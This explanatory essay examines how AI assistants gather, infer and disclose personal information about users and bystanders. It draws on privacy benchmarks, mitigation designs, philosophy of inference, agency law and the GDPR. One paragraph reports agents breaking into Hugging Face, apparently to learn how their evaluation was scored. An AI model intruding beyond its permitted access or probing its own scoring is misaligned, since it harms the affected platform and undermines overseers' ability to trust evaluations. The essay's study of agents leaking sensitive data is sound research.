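Agents can send tools more personal information than a task needs. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the hospital's name and full address to the weather service, which needs only the city. Li and Xu gave 20 everyday requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, and between 81% and 88% of the models' tool calls included unnecessary sensitive information. When Li and Xu instructed the models to minimise it and gave examples, 36% to 76% of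 calls still included some. These are small tests of old models, and Li and Xu chose requests that naturally contained personal information, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use.

Agents can also read too little. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of ten models in public-service scenarios, found that agents free to decide what to do read records but didn't act on them, while agents given an instruction acted without checking the records. It identifies the main near-term risk as missing work and documents that contradict the records. A rule that only discouraged reading could make this problem worse.

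#### Newer models

The newest models that Zhang and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *AgentCIScope*, running 936 tasks on 12 agents, including some built on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents disclosed protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, each running in its own developer's software. The same model's rate could differ by more than ten percentage points depending on the software it ran in.

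These results concern disclosure. They can't show whether newer models acquire less protected information, because the researchers put that information in documents the agent had to open. The researchers also worded the tasks to make disclosure more likely, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, although no task asked for the protected information directly.

The agents disclosed some kinds of protected information much more often than others, averaging 17.1% of cases for credit card details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Guo and colleagues classed an item as protected only if a language model judged its disclosure inappropriate from three points of view, including that of someone who cares little about privacy. The high rate for preferences is therefore hard to attribute to an overly strict standard. The rate is a particular concern for assistants that infer what users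 want, because they may reveal the preferences they infer to other people.

An agent can also collect information for a purpose unrelated to its user. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, judged that August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scoring them. An agent that learns a scoring rule learns which actions earn a high score, but not necessarily what its principal wants.

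### Before the agent reads

The earliest restraint is to limit what a tool returns. In the cases about extra fields, an agent could request "glucose, hba1c" or use an asterisk to get the patient's entire record. It could see the names of the available fields before requesting any values. These features make a narrow query possible, but the agent still has to choose it.

A *scoped view* removes that choice, because the system returns only approved information, whatever the agent requests. For Layla's book club, a map service could report whether each member's journey would take more than an hour without giving the assistant anyone's home address. The assistant could still answer her question, and it would have no addresses to disclose later.

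Zhang and colleagues recommend controls of this kind but tested only instructions, so they did not measure how much the controls would reduce usefulness. Their cases couldn't have shown much of a reduction anyway, because the minimum scope was always enough to complete the task. The reduction is likely to be larger when an assistant has to infer what the user wants. A calendar view showing only free and busy times would keep Emma's fertility appointment private, but it would also hide the brother's birthday. In a company, the person responsible for a workflow could work out the right view with a privacy reviewer, while for home users the developer would probably have to choose one default for everyone.

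A separate *data minimiser* can choose which user data an agent receives for each task. AirGapAgent, a 2024 system by Bagdasarian and colleagues, was an early example. As Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, it gives the agent that talks to outsiders only the user data the task requires, so an outsider who manipulates the agent can't get the rest.

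The minimiser still has to determine which data a task needs, which Kochar and colleagues list as an unsolved problem for requests in ordinary language. It also needs enough information about the data to select from it, so some software may still examine the whole inbox. The choice is especially difficult when guessing what the user wants, because a minimiser would pass on the brother's birthday only if it had already inferred that the tickets might be a present.

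### Before the agent sends anything

*ToolMinimize* acts later, between the agent and the tool it is about to use. It can stop some of the information in the user's records from reaching other companies, but it doesn't limit what the agent reads. The program looks for sensitive details in each outgoing request and checks the tool's technical description to see which fields the tool requires. It can then delete a detail, shorten it, replace it with a harmless placeholder or make it less precise, such as by changing the hospital's address to "New York, NY".

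In a test with 307 live calls from three models, this lowered Li and Xu's measure of unnecessary disclosure by 81% to 92%. The measure adds up the items that weren't needed, giving more weight to sensitive items and to those sent to recipients with fewer privacy obligations. It counts only items that the program detects, so the real reduction is smaller. Without an additional language tool, the program found 43.5% of direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers.

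Li and Xu report that every rewritten request in that test remained valid, but this only means each request had the right form and kept the fields the tool needed. When they carried out 20 tasks from start to finish, 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four needed directions, but the program had removed the addresses. On 50 scenarios adapted from outside their benchmark, only 60% of requests remained valid.

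Blocking requests can prevent far more tasks from being completed than rewriting them does. Li and Xu compared their program with a version of PrivacyChecker, another tool, that blocked any request that would send highly sensitive data to an outside service. Only 3% of scenarios could go ahead. When they limited the rule to health and financial data, 37% could. They had deliberately filled the scenarios with sensitive data, so blocking would stop a smaller share of tasks in everyday use. But many useful tasks involve such data. For example, an assistant can't book a flight if it refuses to send the passenger's name to the airline.

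### Letting the user set the limits

None of these technical limits reveals what a particular user is willing to share. Kochar and colleagues propose letting users decide separately whether an agent may be present, what it may collect, how it may use and share that information, whether it may stay after the task, and which decisions it may make alone. By default, an agent would collect and keep only what the user's task requires. A user could also forbid it to enter new apps or gain new access unless told to. Under such a rule, Muse would have needed the Meta employee's approval before reading her sister's message through her phone's notifications.

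Current AI products give users only partial control over their data. In October 2026, researchers examined the documented controls of 30 AI products from 18 companies. Only 14 of the 29 products where the choice applied let users opt out of having their data sold or shared for advertising, and only 6 of the 30 let them refuse human review. Only 40% of the settings had a documented default. Gemini keeps even "temporary" chats for 72 hours, and Claude keeps them for 30 days. The researchers relied on what companies said about their controls and did not test whether the controls worked.

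Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes to show how the choices could work. In one, a user makes eight ordinary searches, including ones about signs of anxiety and the side effects of the diabetes drug metformin. Without any restriction, the system builds a profile of the user's health, money, housing and employment. With the restriction, it still draws the inferences but doesn't store them. In another prototype, a software update adds a tool that sends email and one that tracks behaviour, and both stay off until the user approves them.

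For four of the prototypes, the researchers report that the user got the same answer with the controls on, but they give no measurements. In these examples, the controls mainly stopped the system from keeping or reusing information after it had answered, which would rarely change the answer. The controls are more likely to cause problems across sessions, as a fifth prototype shows. A user mentions in one session that they are vegetarian and on a tight budget, then asks about restaurants in the next. If the assistant has discarded the first session, the user has to repeat both facts or risk being recommended an expensive steakhouse. The prototype also offers milder settings, such as keeping an archive that the user can read but the assistant can't recall.

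Whether a user can rely on a setting depends partly on where the agent runs. Users can check their own computer to see whether the agent has kept a session, but when the agent runs on a company's servers, they have to trust the company to delete the session.

### Profiles the user can correct

A profile that users can see and correct lets them intervene after the assistant has acquired information and drawn a conclusion from it. If the concert receipt has produced the entry "likes heavy metal", the user can delete it or add that the tickets were a present, and can decide how much to say about the brother. Showing where each entry came from, as General User Models do, helps because a user who sees only "likes heavy metal" may not realize that the entry is based on one receipt.

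Corrections can fail, though, because the user has to notice the mistake and the assistant has to apply the correction, which Google admits Gemini sometimes doesn't do. A deleted entry may also return if the receipt it came from stays in the inbox and the assistant reads it again, so a correction should apply to the inference as well as the stored sentence.

Deleting an entry doesn't undo collecting the information either. If the assistant has already passed the information to another service, the user's correction may never reach that service. The brother can't correct the entry about himself unless the user shows it to him.

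## When using other people's information is appropriate

It can be inappropriate for an assistant to make a note about a user's brother even if the note is accurate. Developers therefore need an account of which information about other people an assistant may use, and for what. AI researchers mostly rely on *contextual integrity*, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The privacy filter in General User Models draws on it, as do many recent privacy tests.

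### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum holds that norms govern personal information everywhere and vary with the setting. As Rumbold and Wilson explain in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2018), she rejects the division that older theories make between a protected private sphere, such as home and family, and an unprotected public one.

She describes a flow of information by its *sender*, its *recipient*, its *subject* (the person it is about), the *type of information* and the *transmission principle* (the terms on which it passes). A woman who tells her doctor about a miscarriage sends medical information about herself in confidence. If the doctor tells a specialist who will treat her, the recipient changes but the flow still fits the norms of medicine, whereas telling the woman's employer would break those norms.

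A flow of information that breaks a setting's norms is suspect, but Nissenbaum allows that a new practice may serve the setting better than the old one. Postal clerks weren't supposed to read people's letters, but spam filters read everybody's email and few senders mind. An assistant that reads the same email might deserve less tolerance, because it could tell its user what the sender has been doing, which a spam filter doesn't do.

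### Five cases

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to plan a dinner for six next Saturday. One guest, Dana, is eight weeks pregnant and has told only her partner. The assistant could search more and more widely for information about Dana.

| What the assistant does | What it learns about Dana | Who supplied this, and on what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Reads Ruth's calendar | She is coming on Saturday | Ruth, for her own planning |
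| Reads Dana's message to Ruth | She is off wine and gets tired early | Dana, as one friend to another |
| Searches Dana's public profile | She has stopped posting about her running club | Dana, for anyone who cares to look |
| Combines these sources | She may be pregnant | Nobody |
| Keeps a lasting profile of Dana | All of the above, for any later task | Nobody, for that purpose |

Dana is the subject in every row. The recipient is the assistant and, unless it runs entirely on Ruth's own device, the company that provides it.

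Reading the calendar is the easiest case. Ruth wrote the entry to help her plan, and the assistant uses it for that purpose. Reading it would be less innocent if the entry were "drive Dana to her scan", because Dana presumably told Ruth that in confidence.

Dana's message is about the dinner, so an assistant that orders something without alcohol does what Dana would expect Ruth to do. But the assistant is a new recipient of the message, and how much that matters depends on whether the software deletes the message afterwards or a company stores it. Searching two years of their other messages for hints would be much harder to defend, since Dana didn't write those to help with a dinner.

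People may object to some uses of their public profiles, even though anyone can read them. In 2014, Samaritans, a British and Irish charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched an app called Radar. It alerted users when someone they followed on Twitter posted something that suggested distress. Radar didn't inform the people it monitored or ask for their consent. Samaritans said that user privacy was "not an issue" because all the tweets were public. Within days, a petition accused the app of breaching people's privacy, and Samaritans permanently withdrew it nine days after the launch. The anger doesn't prove that Radar was wrong, but it shows that people who post in public may still expect nobody to comb through their posts for signs of illness. Checking Dana's public profile to see whether she is a vegetarian is closer to what she would expect of somebody cooking for her.

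Contextual integrity is harder to apply when the assistant combines sources, because nobody sent the information that Dana may be pregnant. If the assistant tells Ruth, there is a flow of information to judge, and it breaks the familiar norm that a pregnant woman chooses whom to tell and when. The theory is less useful for judging an inference that the assistant keeps to itself.

A lasting profile lets the assistant use a remark for purposes the speaker didn't have in mind. Dana mentioned the wine for one dinner. If Ruth is also her manager and asks the assistant in March who should lead a project that runs until autumn, the same remark could keep Dana from getting the job. This case is plausible because Meta's Muse already has a routine that can create pages about the people around its user.

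### Whether an inference can violate privacy

Rumbold and Wilson start from an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Suppose you own a picture you want nobody to see, but you leave it where a visitor would have to go to some trouble not to look. Thomson held that you have waived your right to keep it private, even though you did so by accident. By the same reasoning, you have waived any claim over what the visitor infers from the picture.

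Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right by accident, because waiving is deliberate. An accident can only make a particular duty impossible to fulfil. If your neighbours argue so loudly that you can't help hearing them, you can't have a duty not to hear. But you can still avoid listening closely or repeating what they said. Similarly, someone who receives a salacious email meant for another person shouldn't read it or pass it on.

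Rumbold and Wilson then extend this to inference. In their example, Annabel, a famous actress, has a rare genetic disorder that she keeps secret. To promote medical research, she posts her DNA online under her own name, without realizing that an expert could find the disorder in it. Brian, a researcher, finds it and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis, so in their view she keeps her right over the diagnosis and Brian violates it. They answer the objection that Annabel was careless and got what she deserved by pointing out that people who leave their keys in the car still own the car.

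Rumbold and Wilson accept an uncomfortable consequence of this view. If Annabel met Sherlock Holmes at a party and he worked out her condition from her stories, he would infringe her right just by making the effort, even if he told nobody. Someone who pieced together from remarks at a family meal that their sister had lost her job would also infringe her right, if they knew she was trying to hide it. Rumbold and Wilson soften this by pointing out that people often can't help drawing a conclusion. For example, if a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef, you may know from one mouthful of his coq au vin whether it's true.

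#### The case for free inference

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends what he calls the Inference Principle, which holds that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith doesn't know that this means his kidneys have failed, and he wouldn't want Tom to know it. Tom infers it, and Mainz finds it implausible that Tom has wronged Smith.

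Mainz also applies the principle to machines. In his example, Jones often tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data, finds that owners of this truck usually vote Republican, and concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones wanted to keep his vote to himself. Mainz argues that because Tim did nothing wrong at any step, the result can't be wrong either. He compares this with Robert Nozick's theory that a distribution of property is just if it arose from a just starting point by just steps.

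He also argues that if Tom violated Smith's right, then merely having a thought could violate somebody's rights, which most philosophers doubt. *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy* goes further and argues that acquiring information isn't an action, since it only means ending up in a certain internal state. On this view, people can have rights against particular ways of getting or using information, but not against others coming to know it.

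The argument about thoughts is much less convincing for an assistant than for Tom. Tom can't help understanding the word "dialysis", but an assistant connects Dana's message to her running club only because its developers made it search for such connections, and they can leave that step out. The argument from innocent steps also has exceptions. Following a stranger home is harmful, even though each step along the same street is harmless.

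Mainz's principle is also less permissive than it sounds, because it covers only legitimately obtained information. In his examples, Smith and Jones chose to tell the person who drew the inference, whereas Dana told Ruth, not the company that runs Ruth's assistant. Mainz adds that if Tom had asked Smith questions whose significance only Tom understood, he might have obtained the answers illegitimately, by deception. An assistant would come close to that if it suggested that Ruth ask Dana how she felt about coffee these days. So Mainz could object to how an assistant learned about Dana's pregnancy, as could Rumbold and Wilson, though for different reasons.

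#### Statistics and X-rays

Most people agree that looking at someone's body or belongings with an X-ray device without permission would violate that person's privacy. In 2021, writing about privacy and statistical evidence, Lauritz Munch argued for a "symmetry thesis", which holds that there is no good reason, as far as privacy is concerned, to treat someone who gets exactly the same information from statistics any differently. Mainz answers that his own principle explains the difference, because statistical inferences can start from information that someone obtained legitimately. His answer is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the principle.

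However, statistics seldom provide exactly the same information as an X-ray. Suppose 4% of women like Dana are pregnant at any time, and that clues like hers (no wine, early nights, no running) turn up in 60% of those who are pregnant and 6% of those who aren't. The clues raise the probability that Dana is pregnant from 4% to 29%. An assistant that reasons well would then only suspect that she is pregnant, and the suspicion is more likely to be wrong than right. A wrong suspicion could still hurt a woman who has been trying for years to have a child. Rumbold and Wilson's account barely addresses that harm, because it protects facts that people have kept private, and if Dana isn't pregnant, there is no such fact to protect.

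### If a friend may guess, why not an assistant?

Thoughtful people make such guesses constantly. A friend who sees Dana refuse wine and soft cheese will probably wonder whether she's pregnant. If the friend is kind, she'll buy ginger beer for next time and say nothing. Nobody would accuse her of spying, and Dana might be grateful. If an assistant shouldn't do the same, it must differ from the friend in some way that matters, most likely in scale, permanence or disclosure.

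Any harm grows with the number of people assistants make inferences about. If assistants looked for these clues in 100,000 women like Dana, the same figures imply that 8,160 would show them. The assistants would correctly suspect 2,400 of being pregnant and wrongly suspect 5,760. Scale also removes a protection that people now have without trying. Dana can be careful around one perceptive friend, but not around the assistants of everyone she knows. But scale alone doesn't explain why a single inference would wrong her. If each inference were as harmless as the friend's, the main objection would be that together they make it harder for anybody to keep a secret.

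Permanence better explains what is wrong with a lasting profile. A friend's hunch fades or gives way to the truth, while a stored entry about a pregnancy may stay unchanged after a miscarriage. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) takes a similar view. Because personalization depends on inference, the paper does not treat inference as a violation in itself. Inference becomes a privacy matter when a system derives sensitive knowledge beyond what the task needs or the user would reasonably expect, particularly if it keeps that knowledge, reuses it elsewhere or uses it against the user. This test protects the user, but it applies at least as well to Dana, who expects nothing of Ruth's assistant because she may not know Ruth has one.

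Disclosure matters most, and here an assistant differs from the kind friend, who keeps quiet, because its job is to tell its user things. If it says to Ruth, "I left out the soft cheese because Dana may be pregnant", it has told one of the people Dana was keeping the news from. Rumbold and Wilson note that people may want to keep a fact from one person in particular, as when someone hides from a loved one that they were adopted but wouldn't care if anyone else knew. Telling only the user can therefore do as much harm as telling a stranger.

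#### What a reply gives away

An assistant can also reveal a secret without mentioning it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers wrote memories of everyday facts for ten invented users, then added three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute at a time, such as diabetes, pregnancy, Muslim faith or low income. An AI model then answered ten routine requests on each user's behalf, about things like a conference hotel or a company dinner. A second model saw only the reply and guessed the user's sensitive attribute.

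The researchers counted only combinations in which the request could be answered properly without using the sensitive records. They also subtracted the rate at which the second model named the attribute when the first had not been given those records. The table shows how often at least one of five replies used a word for the attribute ("stated") and how often at least one led the second model to name the attribute as its first guess ("guessed").

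| Model | Stated | Guessed | Stated, with privacy instruction | Guessed, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

When told not to overshare, most models almost never named the attribute, but their replies still contained clues to it. For pregnancy, these included requests for pasteurized food, non-alcoholic drinks, an aisle seat and a room near the toilets. Under the same instruction, removing the attribute's name from the records made almost no difference. GPT-6.1 Sol's replies gave the attribute away 20.6% of the time without the name and 21.0% with it.

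Much of this came from help nobody had asked for. The instruction increased discretion while lowering the share of replies that met all the user's stated needs by at most 2.3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues suggest meeting such needs without revealing the reason for them, for example by asking whether a hotel room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine. If a reply could still reveal private information, they suggest that the assistant warn the user and get approval before sending it.

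These rates probably overstate what an ordinary hotel clerk would notice, because the researchers told the second model to look for secrets and counted the worst of five replies. The leaks also concerned the assistant's own user, not an associate. But if Ruth's assistant emails the restaurant to ask for pasteurized cheese for Dana and copies in all the guests, the clues will be the same, and asking Ruth for approval won't protect Dana.

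### What people say they would accept

Philosophers' intuitions about Annabel and Smith differ, so it helps to know what other people think. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chats. Their tool, the Reflective Layer, adapts General User Models to exported chat histories and links each inference to the messages behind it. Participants rated 215 inferences, about half of which they had picked themselves. The rest were those the tool scored as most sensitive.

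Participants were generally more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them. The 23 inferences that were both intrusive and surprising averaged 1.74 for comfort, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. One woman didn't dispute the tool's inference that she might be socially isolated, but she hadn't expected anyone to be able to tell from her chats.

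Accurate inferences could still make participants uncomfortable. Fifteen did, as did 22 inaccurate ones. Participants were also less comfortable with ChatGPT's provider using inferences about their relationships (a comfort rating of 3.11) than inferences about their interests (4.17).

Comfort also varied with who would use the inferences and why. Across all the inferences, it averaged 3.75 if the provider used them to improve future conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used them and 2.34 if outside tools used them to take actions. Each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people minded the recipient or the purpose. In interviews, participants said they had chosen to deal with the provider and accepted the trade-off, but had not done so with the others. An associate hasn't accepted any trade-off with the provider either. If that reasoning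 is sound, Dana should feel about Ruth's assistant roughly as these users felt about advertisers. Monteiro and colleagues didn't test this, because participants judged only inferences about themselves, as in the PRIVA-SEE study. The participants were also mostly young and very familiar with AI.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER*, came closer to asking people like Dana. They gave 169 people short scenarios in which somebody shares information in a way that breaks privacy norms, such as a coach telling a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. Each participant took the same role throughout, as sender, subject or recipient, and said whether they would be comfortable with each of nine versions of the disclosure. The versions differed in how detailed they were and how easily someone could identify the subject.

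With all three roles combined, participants accepted 73.8% of the vaguest anonymous versions and 29.2% of the most detailed versions that identified the subject. For the dinner, this suggests that "one guest isn't drinking" is much more acceptable than a sentence that names Dana and gives a reason. Participants accepted about half of all versions, even though every scenario started from a breach of the norms, which suggests that norms are a rough guide to what any one person would mind.

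An assistant may be able to predict some of what Dana would mind. Guo and colleagues gave language models a new scenario and asked them to predict a participant's nine answers. GPT-5.4 was right 61.9% of the time with no information about the participant. Its accuracy rose to 72.5% after it had seen that person's answers to six other scenarios, which still left more than a quarter of the answers wrong. This method would also be awkward to use for an associate, because the assistant would have to collect a record of Dana's privacy choices to find out how much it may collect about her.

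### Why the user's consent is not enough

Developers usually ask the user for permission. That works when the information concerns only the user, but information about one person often reveals something about another. For example, someone who publishes their genome also reveals most of their identical twin's.

Economists call an effect on somebody outside a deal an *externality*. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses a market in which a company buys personal data from people whose characteristics are correlated. An example with invented numbers shows how such a market can go wrong. Suppose complete information about either Ruth or Dana is worth 1 to the company, while Ruth values that much privacy at 0.5 and Dana values it at 3. If their characteristics correlate at 0.9, Ruth's data alone remove 81% of the company's uncertainty about Dana (0.9 squared).

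| If Ruth sells her data | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| The company learns about Ruth | +1.00 |
| The company learns about Dana | +0.81 |
| Ruth loses privacy | −0.50 |
| Dana loses privacy | −2.43 |
| Total | −1.12 |

Ruth will sell for anything above 0.5, and the company will pay that. Both benefit because neither bears Dana's loss, but the sale does more harm than good overall. If the company then offers to buy Dana's own data, she might accept 0.57 instead of 3, because she has only 19% of her privacy left to protect. An observer who looked only at the price would think Dana cares very little about privacy.

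Friends usually resemble each other much less than this. With a correlation of 0.3, Ruth's data would remove only 9% of the uncertainty about Dana. But an assistant with access to Ruth's messages hardly needs the correlation, because Dana's own words are in the inbox. Ruth also gets help with her dinner instead of money, but the problem is the same. Her consent shows that the exchange is worth it to her, but not how it affects Dana.

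*Too Much Data* proposes, as one remedy, that a trusted intermediary remove from shared data whatever it reveals about people who chose not to share theirs. For an assistant, a similar filter might hide what Dana wrote unless the task needs it. The filter would sometimes remove a detail that would have corrected a bad guess, as with the brother's birthday.

### A cost or a limit

Treating Dana's loss as an externality implies that enough benefit to other people could justify it. The earlier calculation about the concert tickets worked the same way, subtracting any harm to the brother from the value of checking his birthday. This is sensible when little is at stake. Hardly anyone would want an assistant to ignore a friend's birthday in its user's own calendar because the friend hadn't given permission.

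For sensitive matters, weighing the user's benefit against the harm to someone else can give troubling results. If a profile of Dana benefits Ruth by 0.1 on each of 500 occasions, the total benefit of 50 would outweigh a harm of 40 to Dana. The assistant also has to estimate that harm, although it works for Ruth, knows Dana mostly at second hand and would probably never hear from her if it was wrong. The CIDER results suggest that such estimates would often be wrong even with good data about her.

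The assistant could instead treat her claim as a limit that rules out some sources and inferences before it weighs anything. Rumbold and Wilson's talk of rights fits this better, though a right need not be absolute. Like a fixed rule to stop when told, a limit doesn't rely on the assistant's estimate of harm, so it holds even when the assistant is confident but wrong. But a limit with no exceptions would be hard to defend. If Dana collapsed at the dinner and a paramedic asked whether she might be pregnant, an assistant that had noticed the signs should tell Ruth.

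A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to consider ordinary facts relevant to the task, such as Dana's message about the wine, but not to make sensitive inferences about the user's associates or keep lasting profiles of them except in an emergency. The line between ordinary and sensitive is vague, and CIDER's participants would draw it in different places. For the dinner, at least, the assistant can avoid the problem by drafting a note from Ruth that asks all the guests what they don't eat or drink, so Dana can decline wine without giving a reason.

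## What law and developers' rules permit

Whether Ruth's assistant has to ask her guests instead of guessing about Dana is partly a legal question. Agency law covers how someone acting for another person should interpret that person's instructions, and data protection law limits what organizations may do with personal information. Developers' rules for their own models cover many situations that the law leaves open.

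### What an agent may assume about its principal

Human agents, such as lawyers, auctioneers and buyers, have always had to work from incomplete instructions. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of United States law on this, isn't legislation, but courts often follow it. Under section 2.01, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has *actual authority* to act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wishes it. Authority therefore depends on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want, not only on the wording of an instruction.

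Section 2.02 extends authority to unmentioned steps that are "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". For example, Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law textbook, says an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf. Depending on the circumstances, this authority can extend much further. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites a case about a chicken-processing plant in a remote place, where authority to hire workers included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

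If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning counts, however odd it is. For example, if an agent knows that a man always calls one particular grill "the steakhouse," it should book that grill when he types "book the steakhouse." Otherwise, the agent should read the words as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the circumstances the agent knows about. An agent who knows that the man's father is visiting should book for more than one.

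Implied authority doesn't cover side effects that the principal had no reason to expect. Open Casebook gives the example of Paul, who hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase agreement, but the seller, who had bullied Paul in childhood, adds a clause that would send Paul's claims over the bullying to private arbitration. Adam has no authority to accept that clause, because no reasonable person would think Paul's request covered it. In a 2018 case, a court held that a lawyer who handled someone's taxes and estate planning had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form.

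A similar clause can bind a principal when accepting it is part of the job the agent was hired to do. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute over terms on packets of roofing shingles that the homeowners' roofers had ordered and opened. The court held the homeowners to those terms, including arbitration, because they had hired the roofers to install shingles and the terms came with the shingles.

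The standard in Section 2.02 implies when an agent should ask, though the section has no separate rule about it. A reasonable person who can reach the principal in seconds would ask before taking a step that is expensive, hard to undo or only loosely connected to the request. The standard also applies at the moment the agent decides how to act. If the man's assistant learns on Friday that his father's flight is cancelled, Tuesday's instruction is no longer a reliable guide to what he wants.

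The standard covers how an agent should interpret an instruction in light of what it already knows, but leaves open how much more it may find out. This gap is important for an assistant with access to an inbox. An assistant that has read ten years of mail has to take more into account to interpret "book the steakhouse" reasonably, but that doesn't mean it was entitled to read the mail.

Agency law gives associates little protection either. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* points out that it covers the outsiders an agent deals with, as well as the agent and the principal. But its rules for outsiders mostly concern contracts and depend on what the outsider knew about the agent's relationship with the principal. Dana isn't making a contract. Another section of the Restatement, 8.11, even requires agents to pass on facts they know the principal would want, unless that would breach a superior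 duty to somebody else. A human agent who worked out that Dana was pregnant could keep quiet only if such a duty applied.

#### Software as an agent

An AI assistant is not an agent in the legal sense. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus on this, and the Restatement's commentary supports it. Agency requires both sides to consent, and the commentary treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. A minority of scholars disagree. Chopra and White, for instance, suggest that software could count as a "constructive agent". Bayern thinks agency law "needlessly complicates" the legal response when an algorithm does something unexpected. *Governing AI Agents* mentions a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous.

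Most of this scholarship therefore uses agency law as a way of thinking about AI. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares actual authority to what computer scientists call a specification, the description of what a program should do. Specifications are nearly always incomplete, and the law has long used implied authority to fill similar gaps in a principal's instructions. The comparison also suggests a standard of loyalty, since a human agent must act for the principal's benefit throughout the relationship. An assistant would fail that standard if it used what it had read in Ruth's mail to steer her towards its developer's other products. But a program can't owe a duty or pay damages. If it books the wrong restaurant, the dispute is between the user, the restaurant and the company behind the program.

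### An inbox under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any information about an identifiable person. Dana's message to Ruth is therefore Dana's personal data as well as Ruth's mail. A stored guess that Dana is pregnant is also her personal data, even if it is wrong.

The GDPR exempts what people do for purely personal or household purposes, so Ruth can keep a guest list and reread her friends' messages without complying with it. But the exemption is narrow. In 2003, under an earlier law with the same exemption, the EU Court of Justice refused it to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page. Ruth would also lose it if she were planning the dinner as Dana's manager. The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the assistant because, under its preamble,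 the GDPR still applies to organizations that provide the means for household activities.

The company's duties depend on its role. A *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, while a *processor* handles data on a controller's instructions. An employer that sets up an assistant for its staff is usually the controller. The company's role is harder to classify in a consumer product, because Ruth chooses the task but the company decides which messages to retrieve, how long to keep them and whether to reuse them. The company is probably a controller for at least those decisions. The case for treating it as one is clearest for something like Muse's hourly routine for creating pages about people, which runs on Meta's instructions rather than at a user's request.

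A controller also needs a legal basis. Ruth's consent doesn't cover Dana's data, so the company would normally have to rely on *legitimate interests*. It must show that it or somebody else, such as Ruth, has a genuine interest in the processing, that the processing is necessary for that interest, and that Dana's own interests don't outweigh it. For data about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects, the company also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent or the person having clearly made the information public.

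#### Purpose and necessity

*Purpose limitation* requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes and not to reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, the controller considers how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive they are and how the reuse could affect the person concerned. "Helping the user" is probably too vague to count as a specified purpose. EU regulators advised in 2013 that a phrase like "improving users' experience" would usually be too vague without more detail.

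*Data minimisation* requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. This resembles the minimum scope that Zhang and colleagues set for each test task, but the adequacy requirement also counts against using too little data. An assistant that read the concert receipt and ignored the brother's birthday could be working from inadequate data. But the Court of Justice treats processing as necessary only if no less intrusive means would reasonably achieve the aim just as well. A search through other people's messages will often fail that test when the assistant can ask its user instead.

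The table applies both principles to Ruth's dinner. No court has ruled on such a case, so the answers are only likely ones.

| What the assistant does | Compatible with planning the dinner? | Necessary for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads Dana's reply about the dinner | Yes | Yes |
| Searches two years of her messages for food preferences | Perhaps | No, because Ruth can ask her |
| Infers that she may be pregnant | No | No, because "no wine" is enough |
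| Keeps a profile of her for later tasks | No | No |

#### What Dana can do about it

In principle, Dana has the right to ask the company what data it holds about her, to object to the processing and, in many cases, to have the data erased. A company that gets her data from someone else must normally inform her within a month. It is exempt if this would take disproportionate effort, as it might for the thousands of people in an average inbox, but it must then protect those people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. Meta's help-centre notice to non-users is an example of such a publication.

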